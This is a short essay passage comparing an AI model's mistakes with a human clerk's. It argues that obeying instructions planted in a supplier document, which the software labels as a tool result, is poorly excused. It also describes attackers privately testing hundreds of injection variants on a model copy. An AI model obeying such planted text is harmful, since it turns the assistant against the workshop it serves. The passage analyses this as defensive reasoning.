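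So the comparison excuses some wrong guesses and some verdicts on borderline requests that human graders disagree about. It is a weaker excuse for obeying planted instructions. A clerk who follows a forged letter has usually seen a convincing signature and had no better evidence. But the workshop's software correctly labels the supplier's document as a tool result, so an assistant that obeys the document has the right evidence in its context and underuses it.

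Even with a similar error rate, a model would be less safe than a clerk, because an attacker can privately test 300 versions of a forgery on a copy of the model and send the workshop only the one that worked. A clerk who received 300 slightly different forgeries would become suspicious long before the last one.
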